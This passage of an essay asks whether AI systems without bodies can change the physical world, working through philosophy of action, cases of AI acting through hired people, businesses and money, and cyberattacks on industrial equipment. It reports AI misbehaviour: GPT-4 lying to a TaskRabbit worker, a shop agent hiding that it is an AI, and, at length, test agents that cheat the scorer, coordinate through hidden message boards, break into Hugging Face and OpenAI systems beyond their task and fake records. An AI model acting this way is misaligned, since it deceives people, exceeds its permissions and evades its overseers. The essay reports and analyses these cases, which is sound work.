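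Fink's answer to a well-known objection further weakens the link between action and the body. Critics had pointed out that people raise their arms by making muscles contract and nerves fire, so raising an arm isn't a basic action. Fink replies that "moving my arm" can mean either that the arm goes up or that I make it go up. Davidson's claim is about the second, which consists in bringing about the internal events that cause the arm to rise. On this reading, the visible motion is an effect of the action, and it is hard to see why that effect has to be the movement of an arm.

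### A cursor, a spirit and a company

Brain implants have made the question of whether acting requires a body a practical one. In 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, played online chess without moving his limbs, using an implant made by Neuralink. The device picks up signals from his brain, and a computer translates them into cursor movements.

At first Arbaugh moved the cursor by trying to move his hand, so the attempt was the basic action. Later he only thought of the cursor going where he wanted. Perhaps he was then moving it directly, much as an experienced driver no longer thinks about the pedals. The case is consistent with the claim that every action rests on a basic one, but not with the claim that every basic action is a bodily movement, unless trying to move counts as moving.

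Not everyone agrees that implant users perform physical actions. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Translation of Thought into Action* (2020) argues that present devices don't meet the conditions for intentional physical action, on either causal or non-causal theories. On that view, a man who wins at chess through an implant hasn't physically done anything to bring about his win, which is hard to believe. In *When Thinking is Doing*, Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu take the more natural view that such events are, on the whole, ordinary actions, and they want the law to widen its definition of action beyond "willed bodily movement".

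A defender of the view that acting requires a body can reasonably reply that Arbaugh still has a living body, and that the implant depends on his brain. His case shows that someone can act without moving their body, but it doesn't show that something without a body can act.

In *The Coherence of Theism* (1977), Richard Swinburne asks whether it makes sense to speak of God as a person without a body. He invites the reader to imagine a gradual change. Drink and drugs stop affecting your thinking, you lose your aches and pains, you become aware of what is happening in distant places, and you can move any object you choose as directly as you now move your hand. Swinburne thinks this story is coherent. If it is, the idea of a basic action doesn't contain the idea of a body, because the person in it can perform many basic actions without moving a body of their own.

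Being able to tell a story about something doesn't show that it could exist, and Elisabeth would have questioned this one. But if the claim that acting requires a body is a claim about concepts, a coherent story is enough to refute it. Swinburne also treats having a body as several separable relations. A person feels pain when something disturbs their body, moves it directly, sees the world from its location, and thinks differently when something interferes with it. An AI system has the last of these relations to its chips, since damage to them disrupts or stops its processing. In that respect, it is more closely tied to matter than Swinburne's spirit, so it is easier to switch off and easier to understand as a cause.

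Companies are a test case for the other half of the argument, the claim that everything an agent does rests on a basic action of its own. They sign contracts and close factories, but they have no bodies. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents. An agent, on their account, has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on both. They argue against treating talk of a group's judgments as shorthand for what most of its members think, using cases like this one. Three directors agree that their company should buy a safety guard only if the danger is serious and the guard would work.

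| | Is the danger serious? | Would the guard work? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company adopts the majority view on every question, it contradicts itself. To avoid this, it needs a rule, such as voting on the reasons and letting the decision follow. Under that rule it buys the guard, although two of its three directors opposed the purchase. To explain the purchase, we have to refer to the company's procedure.

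A company's purchase still takes place because a clerk clicks a button. If an agent can act only through its own basic actions, companies never do anything, and much of commercial law is confused. But if somebody else's basic action is enough, a program could act through a florist who fills its order. A defender of the view that acting requires a body might reply that the clerk has agreed to act for the company, whereas the florist has only accepted an order. That difference does affect who did what. Davidson considers a case in which Jones intentionally gets Smith to shoot Clifford. Nobody would say that Jones shot Clifford, and people may disagree about whether he killed him, but Jones may still have caused the death.

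### Sending a message

Whether an AI agent performs a basic action when it sends an order for flowers depends first on what counts as the agent. If the agent is only the model, it sends the order by outputting a line of text, so the output is the basic action, if anything is. If the agent includes the program that handles its tools, sending the order may be as direct as moving a finger.

The chips have to carry out billions of multiplications to output a line, but that doesn't stop outputting it from being a basic action. A person has to make nerve cells fire in order to point, yet she doesn't point by first performing an action on her nerves. The multiplications are likewise events inside the system, not smaller actions. Davidson's view of the queen also applies here, so outputting the line and ordering the flowers would be one event under two descriptions, and the florist and the courier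 would do the rest.

The claim that basic actions are bodily movements is false if read strictly, because it excludes mental arithmetic and Arbaugh's chess. If "bodily movements" is read as broadly as Davidson wanted, it includes computing, and the claim gives no reason to exclude a computer. McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, suggests that the body has no special place in the philosophy of action. People try to fix things and find love as well as to move their limbs, and it is unclear whether "the body" ends at the skin or includes clothing and tools.

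A defender of premise 2 could grant that outputting text needs no body and still deny that a language model acts, on the ground that it doesn't intend anything. For Davidson, a person is the agent of an event only if what he did was intentional under some description. He imagines a naval officer who presses a button to call for tea and instead fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer sank the ship, even though he didn't mean to, because he pressed the button intentionally. If a wave had thrown him against the button, he would not have been the agent.

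Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, defines agency without settling whether machines really have minds. A system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals. Ward regards this as equivalent to the extent to which it adapts reliably across many environments to achieve coherent goals. Agency on this definition is a matter of degree, and the definition does not mention a body. Ward found the evidence on language models mixed. They did well on many general tasks, but irrelevant features of a request could change what they did. He also reports that many researchers doubt that such models could be said to have mental states, even in principle.

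### A stricter definition of an agent

Those who deny that language models are agents usually have something more demanding in mind. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), complain that most definitions of an agent rely on undefined terms such as "action" and "goal". A thing is an agent, they propose, only if it meets three conditions:

- Individuality: it marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity, without an observer who decides where it begins and ends.
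- Interactional asymmetry: it is an active source of what passes between it and its surroundings.
- Normativity: it regulates those exchanges by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

Each of the three conditions rules out a different case. A gas in a container has no individuality, because the container holds it together. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual and benefits from the warmth, but its mother is the source of the warmth. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but the tremors don't follow any norm of her own. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions, since it keeps rebuilding itself, drives its own movement, and will die if it doesn't reach food.

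Being the source doesn't mean supplying the energy. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it, and a diver falls off a cliff in much the same way as someone who has slipped. Barandiaran and colleagues express the difference in three equations, which in simplified form are:

dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its surroundings. The first two equations describe how each affects the other, which is true of any two things in contact. The last equation describes how, at certain times, the system also changes p, one of the conditions under which they interact. The diver's leap changes p from standing on rock to falling freely, and gravity then pulls the diver down.

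Their full definition describes an agent as a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, and any of them would run down on its own. The network helps to keep itself going by adjusting how it interacts with the world. The theory has roots in enactivism and is modelled on living cells, but its definition doesn't require life. The processes could be chemical reactions, patterns in a brain, or social habits.

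Barandiaran and colleagues do not work through the cases that matter for AI. Applying their conditions gives roughly these results:

| | A distinct individual | The source of its interactions | Norms of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Partly | No |
| Computer worm | No | Yes | No |
| Company | Arguably | Yes, through its staff | Arguably |
| AI agent with tools | No | Partly | No |

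Individuality is the hardest condition for a machine to meet. A thermostat is one thing because a factory put it in one box, and its parts do nothing to maintain each other. A worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, comes closer because its copies produce new copies, but each copy can run without the others and none maintains the computers they run on. A company comes closer still, because sales pay the wages of the staff who produce the sales, and each process would decline without the other. An AI agent relies on engineers to keep its chips working, and observers have to decide whether "it" means the model, the running process or a single conversation.

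All four can be a source of activity to some extent. The thermostat switches the heating on, but only when the room temperature triggers it. A worm opens connections that nobody asked for. An AI agent usually waits for a request, but it may then work for hours, choosing its own steps and changing its situation, for example by installing a program that gives it new options.

Most people would expect an AI agent to fail the requirement that it have norms of its own. The householder sets the thermostat to 20 degrees, and a cold room does the thermostat no harm. The worm's author decides that it should spread. A company that can't pay its bills ceases to exist, and good managers adjust prices and staff to prevent that, so its need for money is at least similar to a cell's need for food. An AI agent's goals come from its training and its user. Barandiaran and colleagues state that a system which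 only optimises a function fixed from outside is not a model of agency.

People also get their goals from outside, through evolution and upbringing. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this, because a person who takes on a social norm makes it her own, and succeeding or failing at it has consequences for her. Failure does change a model during training, but once it is deployed, its weights normally stay the same whether or not the flowers arrive. The conclusion might be different for an AI system that earned money, paid for its own servers and altered its behaviour when funds ran low, because failure would then have consequences for the system itself.

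Xabier Barandiaran returned to the question with Lola Almendros in *Transforming Agency* (2024), which concludes that a language model is not an autonomous agent. They judge that it fails the conditions of individuality and norms, and partly fails the condition of being a source of its interactions. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* gives some support to the table's entry for the company. It argues that this kind of definition can establish autonomous agency for systems that contain people as parts, whereas definitions based on intention cannot. List and Pettit would presumably disagree about intention, but companies can act on either view.

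The strict definition is attractive as an account of what living things have in common, but it is a weak defence of premise 2, because an AI agent fails it for reasons that have little to do with lacking limbs. Putting the same model in a robot would give it arms and cameras without giving it norms of its own. Barandiaran and colleagues also say they don't expect their definition to fit every legitimate use of the word. *Agents and Their Actions* goes to the opposite extreme and argues that even inanimate things can be agents, without any intention.

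### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. The network then linked about 60,000 computers, and the worm reached about 6,000 of them by the usual estimate. It deleted no files. Morris had meant it to spread quietly, but he underestimated how often new copies would arrive on machines that already had one, and the duplicates slowed many computers until they were useless. The affected sites included universities, military sites and medical research centres. According to the court that heard his appeal, dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

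The worm did the damage even though it had no body and, by the strict definition, wasn't an agent. It didn't even serve a norm of self-preservation, since it overloaded the machines it needed. The argument from basic actions concludes only that a bodiless thing cannot act, while premise 2 says that it cannot change the physical world. The first claim supports the second only if nothing but agents can change the world, and floods change it without being agents. Davidson's officer causes the *Bismarck* to sink when he falls against the button, but he isn't the agent of the sinking.

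Some sceptics about AI minds accept this point. In his Contraptions essay, Rao dismisses talk of a machine's intentions as philosophical nonsense, but he lists trading algorithms that lose billions and software updates that disable whole fleets of cars among the ordinary risks of engineering. He expects ordinary engineering to manage them. That is a claim about how well people can control such systems, and showing that the systems aren't agents doesn't support it.

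Agency does matter for blame. A jury convicted Morris, not his program, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The ability to adapt, which is part of the looser idea of agency, also matters for danger. The worm had a fixed set of methods, and programmers worked out how to block them within a few days. A system that tried something else whenever a method failed would be much harder to stop, whether or not it had norms of its own in the strict sense.

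Morris himself tried to stop the worm that night. He and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the worm had clogged the network, and the message got through too late.

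## How software acts through people, money and organisations

The Morris worm clogged computers without human help, but that was all it could do. A program normally needs people's help to paint a wall, open a café or bring a crowd onto a street. Premise 2 is therefore partly a claim about how much people will do at a program's request.

### What a request needs

A program that acts through a person depends on three steps, and each of them can fail.

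| Step | What it requires | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The program sends a message or a payment | An account on some service, and money if the job is paid | The user, the AI company, the platform or the bank |
| A person reads it and works out what the sender wants | A request that seems reasonable coming from that sender | The person |
| The person does it | Time, skill and willingness | The person, and anyone nearby who objects |

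Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that once a user has given an AI agent a credit card or a login, the agent can hire people through ordinary job sites such as Fiverr and Upwork. The people it hires can report what they see, hear or smell as well as do physical tasks. For example, an agent could ask a courier whether food smells bad before the courier delivers it.

People also supply judgement. A motor needs an exact signal, but a florist can choose suitable flowers from an order for "something cheerful". The drawback for the agent is that the florist can also ask difficult questions about the order.

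Companies have used software to direct people for years. Uber's app offers trips to several million drivers and couriers, who seldom deal with a human manager and go where the app sends them because they expect the company to pay. Some payments go through without a person reading the request. On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software at the American brokerage Knight Capital bought and sold shares that nobody at the firm wanted, losing about $440 million in about 45 minutes. A program that uses a language model can also work out what to ask for and whom to ask.

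### A worker, a park and a street

In March 2023 OpenAI published an account of how GPT-4 was tested before its release. In one test, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, gave the model a task that involved a CAPTCHA, the picture puzzle websites use to keep programs out. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. When the testers prompted the model to reason aloud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

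A tester had pointed the model to TaskRabbit and operated the website for it, because the model could not browse. People often retell the story as if the AI had hired someone on its own initiative. The test demonstrated only the second step, in which a stranger who correctly suspected the truth asked about it and accepted a false answer.

Two years later, agents could operate the websites themselves, though badly. In the AI Village project, several language models, each with its own computer, work towards a shared goal for two hours a day while the public watches and chats with them. In 2025 four of them chose the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, they sent eight emails to venues in 26 days. One model made up a budget, a phone and a list of 93 contacts, and the group spent four days looking for the list, although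 several people told them it had never existed. On 18 June, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco, heard the story and voted on how it should continue.

The agents wrote the story, announced the date of the event and recruited its host, but people who wanted the experiment to work did a good share of the rest. The organisers' staff told the agents to give up on a venue and choose a park, and provided someone to film the event. Larissa Schiavo, who volunteered to host after one of the agents advertised for a host on Twitter, writes in *PRIMARY HOPE* that the guests were mostly people she knew. One agent tried to order cheese pizza, and three cheese pizzas arrived a few minutes later, but they were leftovers from a running group that happened to be nearby.

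On 31 October 2024, a crowd lined O'Connell Street in Dublin for a Halloween parade that did not exist. A website that earned money from advertising had listed the parade, people had shared the link, and the police had to tell the crowd to go home. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the If Anyone Builds It supplement, credit a language model with bringing out hundreds of people "without even trying". That slightly overstates the model's role, since the site's owner said that his staff had made a mistake and that AI only helped with the writing. Still, the case shows that text can draw a crowd without anyone intending it. A Halloween parade in Dublin sounded normal and was free to watch, so people came.

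### Shops with an AI manager

Running a business is a harder test, because the same agent has to get many people to do many things over months. In 2025, Anthropic set up a small shop in its office, run by an agent called Claudius, a version of its model Claude. Claudius chose the stock and set the prices, and people carried the goods. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and Anthropic concluded in its first report, *Project Vend*, that "we would not hire Claudius". The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and better tools made the shop profitable in the second phase, although people could still manipulate the agent.

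Andon Labs, the start-up that worked with Anthropic on that shop, then tried the idea on the high street. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, with instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna found painters on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone and paid them when they had finished, according to Blooloop. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how Luna hired shop staff after phone interviews, some only five to 15 minutes long. Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, explaining that telling them would "likely deter good applicants".

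In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee, possibly the first time an AI had fired a person. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. The company eventually told Luna to look up the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. When Pirate Wires sent someone to the shop for *The first human fired by AI* (2026), another employee described the AI boss as "a damn near non-entity".

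The company's second business, a café in Stockholm, opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reports that Mona, given a few basic instructions, arranged electricity and internet contracts, permits for food and outdoor seating, job advertisements, and accounts with wholesalers. Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for the tiny café. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limit on how much text the model can take in at once, which leads the agent to repeat orders it can no longer see. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, the staff explained that they would probably explode.

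Neither business covers its costs. By early May the café had taken in about $5,700 and spent more than three-quarters of its budget of over $21,000, much of it on setting up. By November it was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days running the model cost as much as the café took in, or more, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, thinks the San Francisco shop has no clear purpose except to advertise the start-up.

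Barmann may be right about the motive, but advertising doesn't explain everything that happened. A customer may visit for the novelty of an AI boss, but an electricity supplier signs a contract because it looks like any other contract. The agents got ordinary firms and officials to deal with them fairly easily, but had much more trouble remembering, checking and noticing what mattered. These are weaknesses in managing people that a body would not fix, though newer models may not have them. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's strongest model, and the office shop went from losses to profit within months.

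People also depend on the software. When two doctors tried to buy mugs from Luna in June, the agent was offline and the human employee had no authority to take their money. The Next Web reports that the purchase took about two weeks of emails and that the mugs arrived broken.

### A marketplace for hands

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs for people through a software connection, without clicking through web pages. Its founder, Alexander Liteplo, claims in Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* that it had 500,000 users within two weeks, and JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) put the figure at more than 776,000 by July. One job was to hand a man called David a cold Pepsi at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30. Another listing offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body," and drew 31 applications.

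Sign-ups are a poor measure of what agents get done. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 listings visible on 20 February. Only 99 had come through the software connections, which people can also use, so the number that AI agents posted on their own is unknown. The listings offered 12,049 places for workers, and fewer than 3% had been taken. About nine in ten listings allowed remote work, so most did not need anyone to be physically present.

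The site had far more people willing to work for agents than agents with real work to offer. The supply of workers matters more for premise 2, since a bodiless system needs willing people. Pay was modest, with a median of $25 per worker. Workers also had no reliable way to tell who was hiring them, because 300 of the 303 listings gave the poster's type as human, including every one that came through a software connection. Workers may stop answering, however, after a few experiences like that of one researcher, who applied for a small job, did it and sent proof, but never received an acceptance or any money.

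### Changing people's minds

An agent with no money can still try to persuade people. The largest controlled study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 participants in the UK. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues. The most persuasive set-up moved opinion by 15.9 points on average compared with a control group, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. A month after one of the experiments, somewhat over a third of the effect remained.

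The models were most persuasive when they included many factual claims in their replies. Training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive.

This is a large effect for political persuasion, especially after a conversation of about ten minutes. But the participants were paid volunteers, and moving a slider takes no effort. Outside an experiment, many people would close the chat window. The study measured opinions, so it doesn't show how many participants would have joined a march or lent a stranger their van.

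Attachment to an AI can move people to act without any argument. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, and thousands of users campaigned to get it back. The company restored it for paying customers within days, but permanently withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that GPT-4o had not been trying to recruit supporters, and ask what a capable system could achieve if it did try. The question is reasonable, but any answer extrapolates from what happened. These users wrote posts and threatened to cancel subscriptions, which are much smaller steps than breaking the law for a chatbot.

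On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a chatbot companion on the app Replika about his plan, and it had replied approvingly. Krook notes that the judge counted this encouragement among the reasons for the crime. Chail was mentally ill and had brought the idea to the conversation himself, so the case is much stronger evidence that a chatbot can strengthen an intention than that it could implant one in somebody chosen for the purpose.

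### Property, contracts and bank accounts

No country treats an AI system as a legal person, so an AI can't own a building or employ people, and a bank that has to identify its customers can't open an account in its name. Both Andon businesses therefore depend on a legal person to act for the AI. Luna chose the staff in San Francisco, but Andon Labs formally employs them and signed the lease, as Fortune (2026) reports.

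Software can make contracts for somebody else. Nearly every American state has adopted a model law from 1999 under which two programs can form a contract that binds the people or companies using them, even if no person looked at the terms. Companies can also be held responsible for their software's mistakes. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and made the airline pay the passenger.

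The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that under some American company laws, a person could set up a company, write into its rules that a program makes the decisions, and then leave. The program would then control a company that could own property but had no human members. Many state laws dissolve a company that stays without members, and Bayern's proposal remains an academic argument.

Cryptocurrency is a more practical exception, because whoever knows the secret key can spend the money, and the network doesn't check whether the spender is a legal person. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on Twitter. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the funds. An agent that held its own key would be able to spend the money without legally owning it, and could not go to court if someone took it.

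A more obvious way for an AI to get round the law is to use a human ally. Karnofsky suggests in his Cold Takes essay that AIs could use promises, deception or threats to recruit people to rent property and servers for them. Since the property would officially belong to a person, the authorities might find it hard to notice anything wrong. No one has observed anything like this. The AI would also risk losing the property, because its legal owner might decide to keep it.

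### Refusals, records and divided tasks

A defender of premise 2 can accept all these cases and still say that people are unreliable instruments. The TaskRabbit worker was suspicious, and the Stockholm baristas refused to cook the eggs and put Mona's strangest purchases on public display. People also take advantage of agents. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded a vending-machine agent to give away its entire stock. Every hired helper leaves messages and payment details that an investigator can trace, and the more people a plan needs, the more likely one of them is to talk.

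People can refuse to help with harm only if they can see it. Criminal law has long dealt with helpers who can't, through what Krook calls the innocent agent principle. Someone who gets an unsuspecting messenger to deliver poison is as guilty as if they had delivered it themselves, and the messenger is innocent. The principle depends on there being a guilty person behind the messenger. If an AI agent departed from its user's instructions and set up the delivery, the messenger wouldn't know about the poison, the user might not have intended any harm, and the agent can't stand trial. Krook's remedy includes holding users and hired workers strictly liable for widely known risks, which would give both a reason to ask more questions.

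Dividing a task among many workers makes its purpose still harder to see. Lee used the atomic bomb to show that power requires manpower, but most of the workers who ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know what they were making until the United States bombed Hiroshima. They had a good wage and an employer they trusted, and each saw only a few dials. So a very large workforce can build something without understanding it, if somebody coordinates the work and the workers have a reason not to worry.

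Both conditions are hard to meet. People who don't know the purpose of a job can't tell when it has gone wrong, so the coordinator has to catch every error, and an agent that orders the same gloves twice could not do this. The Oak Ridge workers also trusted a government at war, which had guards, censors and a nearly unlimited budget. A stranger offering $25 over the internet has no comparable standing. The observed cases involve small sums and mostly harmless errands, often with a company or a group of enthusiasts involved. The claim that an AI could assemble thousands of unwitting helpers for a hostile plan extrapolates far beyond these cases.

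Less extrapolation is needed for an agent that already works inside an organisation. A company that puts one in charge of purchasing or staff rotas gives it accounts, a budget and colleagues who expect its instructions. The agent doesn't have to win anyone's trust, because the staff trust their employer. They will question an obviously wrong order, such as 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, but have no particular reason to question one that looks like last week's.

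## How software acts through machines

Hired workers can question an odd order, but in a waterworks or a power station, computers send many instructions straight to pumps and switches without anyone reading them first. Premise 2, that a system without a body cannot change the physical world, has to hold for these machines as well as for hired workers.

### From a number to a valve

An industrial controller is a small, tough computer with wires running to sensors and motors. Suppose one of them looks after a water tank. A sensor at the bottom sends it an electric current of 4 milliamps when the tank is empty, 20 when it is full, and something in between the rest of the time. The controller converts the current into a level:

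level in % = 100 × (current − 4) ÷ 16

A current of 16 milliamps therefore means that the tank is 75% full. If the program is set to open the inlet valve below 80% and close it above 90%, the controller puts a voltage on the wire to the valve. This closes a relay, and a motor opens the valve. The controller then reads the sensor again and repeats the cycle many times a second, for years, usually with nobody watching.

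If someone changes the 90 in the program to 200, the valve stays open and the tank overflows, because the level can never reach 200%. The sensor, the relay and the motor all still work, but nothing in the cycle checks whether 200% makes sense. Something similar happened in Maroochy Shire, Australia, in 2000, when a man the council had turned down for a job took control of its sewage pumps and spilled about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and rivers.

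A number can also set a motor's speed. Many electric motors turn at a rate that depends on the frequency of the current they receive:

revolutions per minute = 120 × frequency ÷ number of magnetic poles

A four-pole motor on a 50-hertz supply turns about 1,500 times a minute. An electronic drive changes that speed by changing the frequency whenever a controller sends it a new value. The stress in a spinning part grows with the square of its speed, so running the part a third faster raises the stress by nearly 80%.

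How much damage a changed number does depends on the equipment it controls. Engineers add protections that no program can override, such as overflow pipes, pressure-relief valves and fuses. Plenty of equipment also has no network connection, presumably including most of the helicopters and vehicles that Steckler thought a swarm of AI agents could not have disabled.

### Natanz and Ukraine

In June 2010 a security company in Belarus found a computer worm, later named Stuxnet. Its target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where centrifuges spun uranium gas. The worm reached the plant's controllers even though they had no internet connection. It made the centrifuges run too fast and at other times too slowly, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated from inspectors' counts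 that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

Analysts disagree about how much this delayed Iran. Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the plant's capacity to enrich uranium grew over the same period. The worm infected about 100,000 computers around the world but damaged almost no machinery outside Natanz, because it was written for one particular arrangement of equipment. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel.

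An attack on Ukraine's electricity grid on 23 December 2015 caused three regional companies to lose control of about 30 substations and left about 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours. The attack relied on people as well as code. Working from far away, they used the grid's own controls to open the circuit breakers one after another. A year later, attackers used a program that sent such commands by itself, cutting off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for roughly an hour.

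These attacks refute the crude version of premise 2, because programs and remote commands broke or stopped heavy equipment without anyone nearby touching it. They are weaker evidence against the careful version, which is about power. Skilled teams, probably working for governments, spent months or years on each attack and knew exactly what they wanted to hit. An AI system would have to do much of that work itself to be dangerous in this way.

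### The break-in at Hugging Face

People chose the targets at Natanz and in Ukraine. In July 2026 AI agents chose one themselves.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each of the test's 898 exercises, an agent must break into a piece of practice software and bring back a code as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and some were impossible because of mistakes in the test. On 8 July the company launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and offline.

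METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the AI agents in a test found a way to leave messages for one another. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research worked on the investigation for six days at OpenAI. By 13 July the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents assigned jobs to hundreds of others. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company with no part in the test.

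The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the automatic scorer worked. Many had already obtained the right codes by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check their method and disqualify them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the campaign did not improve the agents' scores.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged that the target was outside their task. One agent called the activity "arguably unauthorized" and then pointed to the goal of finding a solution. METR found that agents joined partly because they expected the results to be useful to the others.

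The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports a total of about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents they were, reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials. The company had found no evidence that the intruder tampered with its public models or data.

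The attack ended in stages. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, including every central coordinator METR had identified, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. Other agents then spent six days breaking into OpenAI's research computers. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster, and the same day OpenAI began stopping the test runs after a security alert. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI connected the two break-ins on 20 July and announced its role the next day, and that within two days members of Congress had cited the case in a bill on controlling AI systems. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the main model, an internal research system. Fortune adds that the company deactivated and encrypted it.

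OpenAI had missed earlier chances. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages. In early July, its security staff accidentally wiped an earlier message board while repairing a server the agents had overloaded. The leaders of that repair did not know what the board was for, and agents had built a new one by 8 July.

METR's account has weak points. The investigators could not run the main model, and they relied on AI tools to read some 1,300 very long records. Agents had faked entries in at least 96 of those records. The fakes looked like small tests aimed at the scorer, but METR could not rule out having missed more convincing ones.

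The case is evidence that agents can pick a target nobody gave them, work together for days and get into a real company. It is much weaker evidence that machines would plot against humanity, since these agents were trying to pass a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), like OpenAI, has seen such behaviour. It ran one hacking exercise 122 times and found that in ten runs an agent acted without permission against real people or organisations on the internet. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that 17 of the 19 actions came from one Anthropic model, Mythos 5.

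### Practice networks and practice plants

None of those agents opened a valve. To do so, a model would have to get through a company's defences and then operate the industrial equipment behind them.

AISI measures the first with simulated company networks. It spent five months building the hardest, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. On some earlier networks it had planted a weak route for models to find, but here it planted none. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, with no human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

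| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that it had expected the network to withstand attack for much longer. In April, the best model had gotten through a small, weakly defended network in three of ten attempts.

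The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make a public model refuse to hack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a set-up mistake gave the model a head start. Because the public version has safeguards, a customer of OpenAI could not simply aim it at a bank. Those safeguards are less reassuring when an AI acts on its own, because OpenAI's agents were also running with reduced safeguards when they attacked Hugging Face. The lack of a security team matters more, because alert staff at a hospital or a power company might well notice an intruder within 15 hours, and the test does not show how the models would cope with that.

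The evidence from 2026 on industrial equipment is thinner. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete the attack on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial site, although AISI cautioned against concluding too much from this. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May a newer version had succeeded in three of ten attempts, with the caveat that real sites may be better defended. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) describes progress in finding flaws in the small networked devices common in factories and buildings.

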